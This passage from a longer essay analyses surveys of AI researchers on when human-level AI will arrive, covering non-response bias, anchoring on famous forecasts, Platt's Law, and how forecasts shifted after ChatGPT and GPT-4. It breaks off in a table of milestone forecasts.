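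The two original conferences have changed too. In 2016 the researchers contacted 1,634 authors. In 2022 they invited a random half of the authors, because they were sharing the addresses with another survey. They received 738 replies, a 17% response rate, which implies that they wrote to about 4,300 people and that the full list had around 8,700, more than five times as many as in 2016. Grace and colleagues report that respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years, so about half of the people who answered in 2023 had probably not started when the first round took place. ESPAI's dates mostly track the opinion of a fast-growing field, and only to a small extent how the same people changed their minds.

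### The people who did not answer

Most people who receive one of these questionnaires don't answer it. If those who answer expect human-level AI sooner than those who don't, every survey's date is earlier than it would have been if everyone had answered.

Müller and Bostrom worried that skeptics would be less likely to answer their survey, and they had some evidence of this. Their letter asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided, but Dreyfus refused, telling them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If all 45 people from the philosophy conference who did not reply had ticked "never", that group's median would have been "never".

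To find out, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 11 philosophers and 17 of the most-cited authors from those who had not replied, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. Two were from the most-cited group, and their average 50% date was about 2025, 25 years before that group's median. The third was a philosopher, whose date was several decades later than the philosophers' median. (The paper gives two comparisons for this person, which imply 2083 and 2103, so one of them is probably a misprint.) Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry, but three replies out of 28 are too few to tell us much.

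The ESPAI researchers have tried harder than Müller and Bostrom to prevent bias in who responds. Müller and Bostrom's letter mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, so recipients could guess the organisers' interests. ESPAI's invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023 the researchers tested payment on small pilot groups, found it raised the response rate substantially, and offered everyone $50.

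The surveyors also compared people who replied with people who didn't, using public information. In 2016 they found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and found larger differences. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average author, and people from Asia were 84% as likely.

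Only the last of these had a clear link to HLMI dates. Of the people who answered the HLMI question and whose region of study is known, 39% had studied in Asia. If people who had studied in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, their true share of the authors was about $0.39 / 0.84 = 46\%$. Correcting for this adds seven percentage points to a group whose date is 11 years earlier, which makes the combined date less than a year earlier.

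In AI Impacts' FAQ of October 2025, Grace defends the survey against the charge that its volunteers are unrepresentative. Few people leave after seeing the questions: 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so there can't be many of them. She also points out that Asian researchers responded at a lower rate, which makes the dates too late, while critics usually suspect they are too early.

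Much of her defence is about a different result, the median estimate of a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. Her best argument is that the median is still 5% among people who had hardly thought about the subject, and who were therefore unlikely to have volunteered because of it. She does not report the same check for HLMI dates.

The demographic comparisons have a more basic weakness: they can't detect differences of opinion between people with similar backgrounds. Suppose researchers who expected HLMI within 20 years were one and a half times as likely to reply as the rest. They could then supply half of the answers while making up only 40% of the authors, and the median of 20 years would be too short. This could happen even if their jobs, citations and countries were typical.

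Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. She suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. In 2024 the researchers gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only 12 used it, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

If the same sort of optimist volunteers for every ESPAI round, each date is too early by a similar amount, but the fall from 2060 to 2042 is still real. The bias might not cancel out in a comparison with the early surveys, because their organisers approached different people in a different way.

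### Researchers at the leading AI companies

Portfolio reports that, according to the survey's organisers, the 2024 round probably under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Researchers who don't publish there are never invited, so they don't count as non-respondents, and no study of non-respondents can reveal their absence.

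These researchers resemble the attendees of the 2012 AGI conference. Grace and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic as companies that aim to create human-level or transformative AI. People who work there have joined a project that others might think hopeless, and they see results before anyone else does. The argument that AGI researchers are both better informed and more optimistic applies to them at least as well. Müller and Bostrom's overall median gives extra weight to people of this kind, while ESPAI's date of 2042 gives them too little.

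Including the missing researchers would probably make the ESPAI date earlier, but not by much. If they made up a tenth of the field and were all certain that HLMI would arrive before the date in question, the combined forecast would reach 50% when everyone else's average reached about 44%, because $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.44 \approx 0.5$. In the 2023 forecast, the probability rose from 10% to 50% over 20 years, or about two percentage points a year. At that rate, including them would bring the date forward by around three years.

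## Were respondents repeating figures they had already heard?

A date in a survey may not be the respondent's own estimate. Few ESPAI respondents had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive, so many probably made up an answer on the spot. People who do this often start from a number they have heard and adjust it too little. If respondents in different surveys started from the same number, their dates would agree whether or not it was accurate. Grace suspected roughly this in 2015.

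A simple model shows what anchoring would do to a survey. Let $b_i$ be the year that respondent $i$ would have given without hearing any figure, $a$ a familiar figure, and $w$ the strength of its pull, from 0 to 1. The answer is then

$$x_i = (1 - w)\, b_i + w\, a$$

Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 2045. Someone who would have said 2035 says 2040, and someone who would have said 2085 says 2065. Two groups whose medians would have been 30 years apart end up 15 years apart, and news that should bring everyone's date forward by 20 years brings it forward by only 10. Strong anchoring should therefore make answers cluster near well-known dates and respond slowly to events. If the anchor comes from the questionnaire, changing it there should change the answers.

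Respondents could have been repeating a famous prediction, the result of an earlier survey or a number printed in the questionnaire. They could also have been repeating a customary number of years, such as "25 years away", which would move the forecast date one year later every year.

Anchoring should also make individual answers more similar, but they varied widely. According to Adamczewski, the middle 70% of answers in the 2023 survey put a 50% chance of HLMI between 7 and 50 years away, or from 2030 to 2073. Either no single figure influenced respondents strongly, or they would have disagreed even more without one.

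### Famous predictions

People have published predicted dates for human-level AI since 1950. The table lists six well-known ones, taken from the online chronology *Timeline of AI timelines* and Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Biological Anchors*.

| Year of prediction | Predictor | Predicted year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Alan Turing | 2000 | 50 |
| 1965 | Herbert Simon | 1985 | 20 |
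| 1965 | I. J. Good | 2000 | 35 |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | 2010 | 22 |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | 2023 | 30 |
| 2001 | Ray Kurzweil | 2023 | 22 |

None of these dates is close to the 2040–2050 range of most early surveys. Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses it as an example of a clearly stated prediction. Many of the AGI-09 respondents must have known this forecast, but their median date for the same test was 2040.

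Kurzweil predicts the singularity, a much larger change than human-level AI, for 2045, which falls within the early range. *Timeline of AI timelines* also lists 2049 and 2059 among his predictions. All of Müller and Bostrom's group medians and all of ESPAI's published dates are within five years of at least one of these three years. With so many dates to choose from, a match with one of them is very weak evidence that respondents were repeating Kurzweil.

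Survey respondents also tend to give later dates than people who make public predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares several surveys with public statements by similar people, using a collection made for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest roughly matched them. AI Impacts puts the overall difference at around a decade. AI Impacts expected a difference like this because people with exciting or surprising views are more likely to publish them.

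The same comparison splits Kruel's interviewees into two groups. The median was 2031 for the AGI researchers and 2062 for the other AI researchers, though both groups answered the same interviewer in the same period. If a famous date influenced both groups, it did not bring them into agreement. The second group answered before most of the widely quoted surveys existed, yet its median is only one year later than ESPAI's first result.

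### The same organisers and the same questions

The early surveys were closely connected. Bostrom helped run five of the seven samples from 2009 to 2013. Anders Sandberg, who ran the 2011 survey with him, also helped word the 2012–13 questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom used questions similar to those in earlier surveys to see whether the answers changed. Their question about dates closely resembled the 2011 one and used the same three probabilities.

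The median estimate moved from 2040 in the 2009 survey to 2050 in the 2011 survey, even though some people took part in both and could have remembered the earlier questions or their own answers.

In 2012–13, two of the surveyed groups came from events that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and they may have picked up the organisers' own expectations. Of these two, the philosophers gave 2048 and the AGI group gave 2040. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, probably mostly strangers to the organisers, both gave 2050. If contact with the organisers had moved estimates towards a particular date, the two groups from their events should have given similar dates, but the philosophers were much closer to the other two groups than to the AGI group.

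Neither the invitation nor the questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom reprint contains a forecast. The invitation mentions Bostrom's book but gives no date that the most-cited authors could have copied. The two groups could still have agreed on 2050 because of something both had read elsewhere, or by chance, since they gave only 26 and 29 answers.

A later survey asked a similar question but got a later date. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, Toby Walsh's 2017 survey defined HLMI as computers performing human professions as well as humans do, which is close to Müller and Bostrom's definition. The AI experts he surveyed gave 2061, 11 years later than the most-cited authors had given in 2013.

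Respondents may also have anchored on the published results of earlier surveys, but this explains little because it fits only the 2022 result. Müller and Bostrom first published their range of 2040–2050 in 2014, so the researchers surveyed in 2016 could have seen it, yet they gave 2061. That figure came out in 2017, and the 2022 respondents gave almost the same date, as one would expect if some of them were repeating it. The 2022 result was then public for more than a year before the 2023 survey, whose respondents gave 2047.

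### Numbers on the form

Some questionnaires print a list of possible waits, which can suggest what a normal answer looks like. At AI@50 in 2006, the largest number on the list was 50 years, and 81% of voters chose "more than 50 years" or "never". In March 2016, Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect that surpasses human abilities in many fields. *Timeline of AI timelines* gives the results:

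| Answer | Share of 80 respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Most people in both polls chose an answer beyond the largest number they were shown. This makes it unlikely that the numbers lowered their estimates very strongly, but an open-ended answer can hide a weaker effect. Someone whose own estimate was 80 years could have lowered it to 40 after seeing the numbers and still have ticked "more than 25 years".

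Müller and Bostrom's form allowed any year from 2012 to 5000. If people were drawn towards the middle of a printed range, their answers would have moved towards 3506. The form may have made very late answers feel more acceptable, but it cannot have suggested 2040 or 2050.

ESPAI's fixed-years questions about HLMI used the same periods in each round, but the median probabilities respondents gave rose a lot between 2016 and 2023. So respondents can't simply have been assigning standard probabilities to a short, a medium and a long wait.

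### Round answers

The raw ESPAI answers do show heavy rounding. Adamczewski gives the 15th percentile, the median and the 85th percentile for each question in 2023, which makes 18 figures for the questions that asked for a number of years:

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| HLMI, 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
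| FAOL, 10% chance | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| FAOL, 90% chance | 35 | 100 | 500 |

Sixteen of the 18 figures are multiples of five. If people had used every whole number equally often, only three or four would be. In the questions that asked for probabilities, 16 of 18 figures are also multiples of five, counting zero as one.

Rounding is a sign that people are unsure, but it doesn't mean they have heard the number somewhere. Two people who independently estimate 18 and 22 years may both say 20. Rounding can also make groups look more alike than they are. If everyone rounds to the nearest decade, groups with unrounded medians of 2046 and 2054 will both have a reported median of 2050.

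The 2023 respondents seem to have picked a round number of years rather than a particular calendar year. Twenty years from 2023 is 2043, which isn't a well-known prediction, and someone repeating Kurzweil's 2045 would have had to answer 22 years. It is more plausible that they said "20 years" out of habit, but the habit can't have been a lasting one, because the median answer to the same question in 2016 was 40 years.

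### Is AI always 25 years away?

The best-known evidence that people habitually place human-level AI a certain number of years away comes from Armstrong and Sotala, who studied public predictions made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the 50% date if there was one and the midpoint if the predictor had given a range, and used his own judgement for phrases such as "during this century".

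Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) placed the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They considered this weak evidence that experts prefer that range. Researchers may prefer a date 20 years away because it makes their work seem relevant now but can't be proved wrong until late in their careers.

They also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. But a prediction made in 1980 could only have failed by 2012 if it gave a date less than 32 years away. Longer predictions could not be in this group, so its short time frames are partly a result of how they selected it.

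Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing how each person arrived at the prediction, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. Exactly 62 entries had that label. Five people, including Kurzweil, Moravec and Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

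Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the type of person who made them:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The correction weakens the clustering but doesn't eliminate it. In the original data, 34 of 95 predictions (36%) fell within a ten-year range. In the corrected data, 36% fell within a 15-year range. The clustering seems to occur mainly among AGI researchers and futurists. Other AI researchers, the group most similar to ESPAI's respondents, made almost as many predictions of more than 75 years as of 10 to 25 years.

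Müller and Bostrom cited the same spreadsheet when they wrote that predictions cluster around "in 25 years or so", so their remark is not independent support for the claim.

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions that one person had made within ten years, and added a few missing predictions, which reduced the dataset from 95 predictions to 65. The year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI had a correlation of 0.13. If everyone had named the same calendar date, the correlation would have been −1, because later predictions would have given shorter waits. These public predictions therefore look more like a constant number of years away than a constant date.

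Most of the 65 predictions were made within 20 years of one another, though, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. The oldest predictions don't fit a constant wait very well. All six from before 1980 were for waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each was equally likely to fall on either side of the median, the probability of this would be only $0.5^6$, or 1.6%.

Platt's Law, named after Charles Platt, is the similar claim that any forecast will put strong AI 30 years away. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky used the law to criticise a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that forecast 2052. Matthew Barnett tested the law by fitting a line to AI Impacts' data. The line fit poorly when he included all the predictions and better when he dropped every date after 2100. The median wait was then 25 years, but dropping the latest dates was bound to shorten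 the waits. Alexander thought that the predicted dates had become later by about a year per year from 1960 to when he was writing, but not obviously since 1980.

In his essay, Yudkowsky gives a fair reply to his own criticism. A sound method might point to about 2050 whenever it was used, and the forecast might just happen to be published in 2020. A single forecast can't show whether the predicted date stays the same or always remains the same number of years away, so we need to compare forecasts made in different years.

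### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

A respondent's own life expectancy could also act as an anchor. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed that people tend to predict that exciting technologies will arrive at the end of their own lives. He named this the Maes–Garreau law after Pattie Maes and Joel Garreau. Maes had reportedly found that public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers matched the years in which the predictors would turn 70. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept her data.

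If researchers predicted that human-level AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, and each survey questioned people of similar ages, the predicted wait would stay roughly constant. Armstrong and Sotala checked 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

AI Impacts used a different test. If the law held, someone aged 30 who expects to live to 80 would predict a wait of about 50 years, and someone aged 60 a wait of about 20, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. In the MIRI data the correlation was −0.017, practically zero. ESPAI's finding that career length does not predict HLMI dates also suggests that the law does not hold. AI Impacts suggests that it may still hold for uploading, since uploading could save a person from death more directly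 than human-level AI could.

### A constant date or a constant wait

The surveys are a better test of whether respondents habitually place human-level AI the same number of years away, because organisers repeated them over 12 years. The median would stay at 2040, as in 2012–13, if respondents kept giving the same date, or 27 years after each survey if they kept giving the same wait. The last two columns show how far each later survey's median was from these two patterns.

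| Survey | 50% date | Years remaining | Difference from 2040 | Difference from a 27-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | +21 | +18 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | +20 | +11 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | +7 | −3 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | +2 | −9 |

(For 2022, AI Impacts first reported a wait of 37 years.)

A constant date and a constant wait can each look correct, depending on which surveys are compared. The dates from 2012–13 and 2024 differ by two years, which suggests a constant date. The waits from 2012–13 and 2023 differ by three years, which suggests a constant wait. Answers from the most-cited authors surveyed in 2013 can support both, since their wait of 37 years matches the first reported result for 2022 and their date of 2050 is close to the 2047 from 2023.

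The AI@50 poll in 2006 and Etzioni's survey of fellows ten years later asked very different questions about different milestones, but together they can appear to show that the expected wait stayed constant. In both, 93% of respondents expected the milestone to take more than 25 years or never happen. However, the share that said "never" fell from 41% in the first poll to 25% in the second.

Neither a fixed date nor a fixed wait fits all five surveys. The dates average 2050 and differ from that by 8.4 years on average. The waits average 30 years and differ from that by 8.9 years on average. The 30-year average happens to match Platt's Law, but none of the five waits was between 28 and 37 years.

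The idea that respondents always predict the same wait fits even worse if we look only at ESPAI, which avoids the change in definition after 2012–13. To keep the 45-year wait of 2016, respondents in 2024 would have had to say 2069, but they said 2042, 27 years earlier. In recent debate outside the surveys, human-level AI has not stayed 30 years away either. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, describes the current debate as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

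The surveys also give mixed evidence on whether respondents react to news. ESPAI's combined date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Alexander (2023), in *Through a glass darkly*, found that the 2022 respondents often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached, which suggests that many had not kept up with progress. But according to AI Impacts, the expected wait fell by one to five decades, depending on the milestone, between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were fourteen months apart and used mostly identical questions.

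Anchoring strong enough to keep the date fixed would have prevented such a large change, unless respondents had switched to a new anchor, but weaker anchoring would have allowed it. If $w$ were 0.5, the 13-year fall in the HLMI date would mean that respondents' own estimates had moved by 26 years. We can't distinguish that from a 13-year change of opinion with no anchoring using the survey results alone.

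### What evidence would identify anchoring?

An experiment could measure the pull directly. Before asking for a date, researchers could tell a random half of respondents that an earlier forecast gave a low figure, $a_L$, and tell the other half that one gave a high figure, $a_H$. If the two halves then have median answers $m_L$ and $m_H$, the model gives

$$w = \frac{m_H - m_L}{a_H - a_L}$$

Suppose one group of respondents saw the year 2040 before giving their estimates, another group saw 2090, and their median estimates were 2045 and 2065. The medians would differ by 20 years and the figures by 50, so the pull would be 20 divided by 50, or 0.4. A third group that saw no figure would show what people say without a prompt. This experiment would measure how easily a figure sways respondents, but not which figures they had heard before the survey.

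To test whether respondents were repeating figures they had heard, survey organisers could ask which forecasts they remembered, then compare the answers of people who knew a particular date with those of people who didn't. A difference between the groups wouldn't prove repetition, because people who read forecasts may already expect AI sooner than others do. It would be better to ask respondents for their own date first, so that recalling other forecasts didn't influence it.

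No survey in the record appears to have asked respondents which forecasts they had already seen, or to have shown a forecast to some respondents and not others. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire asked about respondents' expertise and discipline but not about forecasts they had seen. Its opening question about research approaches may have influenced the dates they gave, but everyone got that question, so there is no comparison group that would show its effect.

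ESPAI comes closest to testing this, because it assigns the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms at random. The large difference between their results shows that dates are sensitive to the questionnaire. But the forms differ both in the numbers respondents see and in what they are asked to supply, so the difference can't be attributed to anchoring. The late FAOL dates are more suggestive, because respondents had just given a date for an occupation that is very hard to automate. If that answer acted as an anchor, it came from the respondents themselves and moved the FAOL date away from the HLMI date.

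The raw answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey are online, so a partial check is possible without a new survey. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is useful to look for because hardly anyone would reach it by rounding. If far more respondents chose 2029 than 2028 or 2031, some of them were probably repeating it. This check would not work for 2050, which is a round number as well as a common forecast.

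## Were respondents reading the same evidence?

Respondents who had never heard each other's forecasts could still have given similar dates if they were looking at the same evidence. In both 2012 and 2023, AI researchers knew that computing power was getting steadily cheaper, could easily find estimates of how much computing the human brain does, and could judge how fast their own area was advancing. If this evidence suggested a date of about 2045, respondents to surveys a decade apart would give dates near 2045.

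### Why steady progress can give a steady date

Hardware is the simplest case. Suppose human-level AI becomes feasible once an affordable computer matches the brain's computing power, $B$. Write $C_S$ for the power of an affordable computer in the survey year $S$, and suppose this grows 20-fold every decade. The date is then

$$T = S + 10 \times \frac{\log (B / C_S)}{\log 20}$$

(The growth rate comes from ESPAI's 2016 questionnaire, which AI Impacts reprints. It puts the fall in hardware costs over the previous ten years at a factor of 20.)

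If computers in 2012 were 8,000 times too weak for human-level AI and became 20 times more powerful each decade, they would catch up in three decades, in 2042, because 20 × 20 × 20 is 8,000. By 2022 they would be 400 times too weak and would need two more decades, which again gives 2042. As long as hardware improves at this rate, the predicted date stays the same and the wait gets a year shorter each year.

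People using this method could still disagree a lot, because published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several factors of ten, and each factor of ten moves the date by almost eight years. Many researchers would also say that even enough computing power is useless without better algorithms.

The 2016 respondents did think hardware was important. The researchers asked some of them how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if hardware costs had fallen only fivefold, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. The median answer was 50% less. It was also 50% for halving progress in algorithms, 40% for halving either funding or the effort put into training data, and 30% for halving researchers' effort. Only 59 to 71 people answered each question. The questions were also about past progress, so respondents may not have used the hardware trend when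 they chose a date for HLMI.

In 2016, more than half of the respondents who were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive said "not much", but the dates they gave varied widely. Individuals who saw the same evidence evidently did not settle on the same date, so it is not obvious why whole groups should have.

The explanation can be tested, though, because it predicts that researchers will change their dates only when the evidence surprises them. Faster progress than they expected, for example, should lead them to estimate an earlier date.

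### Did dates move when AI advanced?

Between the 2012–13 survey and the first ESPAI round, deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, became the leading approach in AI. The 2016 questionnaire mentioned a system that outperformed professional game testers on 47% of Atari games. It also mentioned DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol two months before the survey opened. Yet the median answer to the most similar question moved from 2040 to 2057.

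Katja Grace found this surprising, but less so because of the stricter definition of HLMI. If the definition accounts for all 17 years, researchers' views may not have changed, or may even have become more optimistic. But Toby Walsh's 2017 survey used a definition close to the earlier one and still got 2061 from AI experts, so the definition probably isn't the whole explanation. Because the respondents and the wording both differed, this interval is weak evidence of how researchers reacted to deep learning.

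The interval from 2016 to 2022 is a better test. AI Impacts asked almost identical questions in both rounds and surveyed authors from the same two conferences. Between the surveys, researchers built much more capable language models, including BERT in 2018 and GPT-3 in 2020. Many respondents must have known about GPT-3, because the paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the two conferences.

The combined date for HLMI still barely moved. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those years were the time that had passed between the surveys.

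Researchers' forecasts for narrower achievements suggest that AI had advanced faster than they expected. *Forecasting AI Progress* compares the 2016 and 2019 forecasts for 18 milestones and finds that 13 had moved earlier. The 50% date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. The 2016 survey asked when a leading laboratory could reach each milestone if it tried, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would reach it and make it public, a change that should have produced later dates.

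So the new respondents in 2019 seem to have been more optimistic about particular tasks but not about HLMI, for which the combined date was 2060. (The evidence for the first half of this is mixed: one statistical test across all the milestones found a clear difference between the two surveys, and another did not.)

The 2019 researchers also checked whether people who expected the milestones sooner expected HLMI sooner. They found no significant correlation, with $p$-values of about 0.70 and 0.79 in two versions of the analysis. This weakens the shared-evidence explanation, because the two forecasts should be related if respondents worked out a date for HLMI from progress on narrower tasks. Each person forecast only three milestones, so the analysis could have missed a weak link, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

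### Did chatbots cause the fall after 2022?

The 2022 survey closed in August, and the next took place in October 2023. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. The combined date was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one. AI Impacts calls the fourteen months between the surveys "eventful" but does not analyse what caused the change.

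The combined wait fell by 12 years between 2022 and 2023 on both forms of the question, which different people answered. According to Grace, respondents who named a year gave a combined wait of 29 years in 2022 and 17 in 2023, while those who named a probability gave 46 and then 34. An oddity in one form of the question therefore can't explain the fall. The four added venues can't explain it either, because their authors gave almost the same HLMI date as authors from the other venues.

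Other forecasts changed in a way that fits the arrival of better language models. AI Impacts reports that the expected wait for a bestselling AI-written novel fell by more than half, putting the expected date at about 2030, and that the expected date for fully automating the work of AI researchers moved 25 years earlier. Most of the other narrow milestones moved earlier too.

However, ChatGPT was only partly new to specialists, because it was based on methods that researchers had been publishing for years, including in the GPT-3 paper. If the 2022 respondents had taken that work into account, the estimates should have fallen less a year later. GPT-4 was a technical advance, but how far they fell suggests that many people changed their minds only after using a chatbot themselves. They would still have been responding to evidence, but later than they could have.

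They might instead have been responding to publicity. In the spring of 2023, well-known researchers signed open letters warning about advanced AI, and anyone who had no view of their own could have picked up the idea that it was close. But much of this publicity was about danger, and respondents did not become noticeably more worried. The median chance they gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% in 2022 and still 5% in 2023, according to Grace and Portfolio. This is modest evidence that they were reacting to what the systems could do. (People tend to answer 5% or 10%, so the median could hide a small increase.)

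By December 2024, the estimated date had moved another five years earlier. If a burst of excitement had caused the first shift, the date might have moved later again once the excitement passed. But the median risk estimate also doubled to 10% in the 2024 round, so the second shift is harder to separate from general alarm.

The release of capable chatbots and GPT-4 is the most likely main cause of the drop in 2023. There was no survey between August 2022 and October 2023, so it's impossible to say how much of the drop came from ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the public debate that followed.

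### What happened when researchers asked the same people again?

Each ESPAI round used a new sample. If the estimated date changes between rounds, experts may have changed their minds, or the new respondents may have held different views from the start. Surveying the same people twice rules out the second explanation.

It also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose answers have a variance of $\sigma^2$ in each survey, and that $n$ people answer each time. With two separate samples, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

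$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

If the same $n$ people answer both times, it is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2 (1 - \rho)}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. People who expect human-level AI unusually late will probably do so both times, and this cancels out when one looks only at the change. With a correlation of 0.8, following 49 people is as informative as comparing two separate samples of 245. But if people answer almost at random, the correlation is close to zero and the advantage disappears.

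The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* included the first attempt its researchers knew of to compare the same people's forecasts over time. They wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 (24%) replied. After exclusions, they could match 49 people to their earlier answers. Each got the original definition of HLMI and the same form of the question as in 2016.

The respondents' combined date moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years, so their expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. If the wait had stayed at 46 years, the date would have been 2065.

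The researchers then checked how often chance alone would produce a change this large, using two measures of the distance between the 2016 and 2019 forecasts. Neither result was statistically significant. A separate test on the raw answers to the fixed-probabilities question found no sign of a change ($p = 0.86$). But with only 49 people, the study could have missed a real shift of several years in either direction.

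The group also didn't fully represent the 2016 sample. Only 14% of those who replied had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave much earlier dates in 2016, which may explain why this group's 2016 estimate was 2062, while the full sample's was 2058 by the same calculation.

The results are still a useful check on the comparison of separate samples. These 49 people showed no sign of becoming more optimistic about HLMI between 2016 and 2019, even as AI improved. They also did not share the new respondents' optimism about narrower milestones. On the fixed-probabilities form, people who answered both surveys gave later milestone dates in 2019 than in 2016 ($p = 0.041$), though the stricter 2019 wording could explain this.

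A similar study covering 2022 and 2023 would have been more informative, because the estimated date changed much more between those years. A study covering 2012 and 2016 would have shown whether early respondents also moved their estimates to later dates.

### Hanson's question about progress

Robin Hanson informally asked researchers what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in 20 years, rather than asking them to guess dates. He began with his own estimate in *AI Progress Estimate*, which was 5–10% for the areas he knew best, those involving reasoning with probabilities. He saw no noticeable acceleration, and thought one could even argue that progress had slowed since Judea Pearl's influential 1988 book. At a conference on uncertainty in AI, he asked a few colleagues with 20 years' experience, and they roughly agreed.

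The poll got similar answers from around ten researchers, though AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the number at about 15. The researchers worked in areas such as analogical reasoning, knowledge representation and natural language processing. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) notes that the only person who reported acceleration worked in the slowest-moving subfield.

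If a subfield has covered a share $f$ of the distance in $y$ years and continues at the same speed, the remaining wait is

$$y \times \frac{1 - f}{f}$$

At 10% in 20 years, the remaining wait is 180 years, and at 5% it is 380 years.

The ESPAI researchers included a version of this question in 2016. They asked how long each person had worked in their area, what share of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time, and whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of that period. A straight-line extrapolation from the answers gives a wait of about 36 years, compared with 372 years for the answers Hanson collected between 2012 and 2017. The larger survey also had more reports of acceleration.

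One likely reason is experience. Hanson asked about progress over 20 years, but the median ESPAI respondent in 2016 had been in the field for six. Many of them had seen only the rapid progress of the deep learning years. Someone who thought their area had covered 15% of the distance in six years would, at the same rate, expect the rest to take 34 years. Older researchers would have averaged that rapid progress with the slower years before it.

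The 36 years from this indirect question is close to the 40 years respondents gave when asked directly for a 50% date. They may have based their dates on progress in their own areas, or the match could be luck. It is unclear what a percentage of the distance to human-level ability measures, and when the percentages are small, slight differences change the extrapolation a lot. If someone's answer for 20 years changes from 5% to 10%, the remaining wait falls by 200 years.

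Around 2012, the direct and indirect methods gave very different estimates. The median wait in Müller and Bostrom's survey was about 27 years. A subfield that had covered 10% of the distance in 20 years would have had to speed up almost sevenfold to cover the rest in that time. Müller and Bostrom's respondents may have expected a breakthrough, or thought that human-level AI didn't require every subfield to catch up. They may also have picked a date that felt reasonable without ever making this calculation.

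Their dates have so far held up better than Hanson's extrapolation. Language models have advanced several of the areas in his poll at once, and nobody could have foreseen this by extending each area's past progress separately. AI Impacts adds that some of the areas most important for human-level AI may not exist yet, so even accurate estimates for today's areas could be misleading.

### How did the shorter forecasts turn out?

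Nobody can yet check forecasts for the 2040s, but the predicted dates for some narrower milestones have passed. The table shows dates from *Forecasting AI Progress*, where the researchers checked which milestones had been reached by January 1, 2022.

| Milestone | 50% date given in 2016 | 50% date given in 2019 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker | mid-2021 | – | July 2019 |
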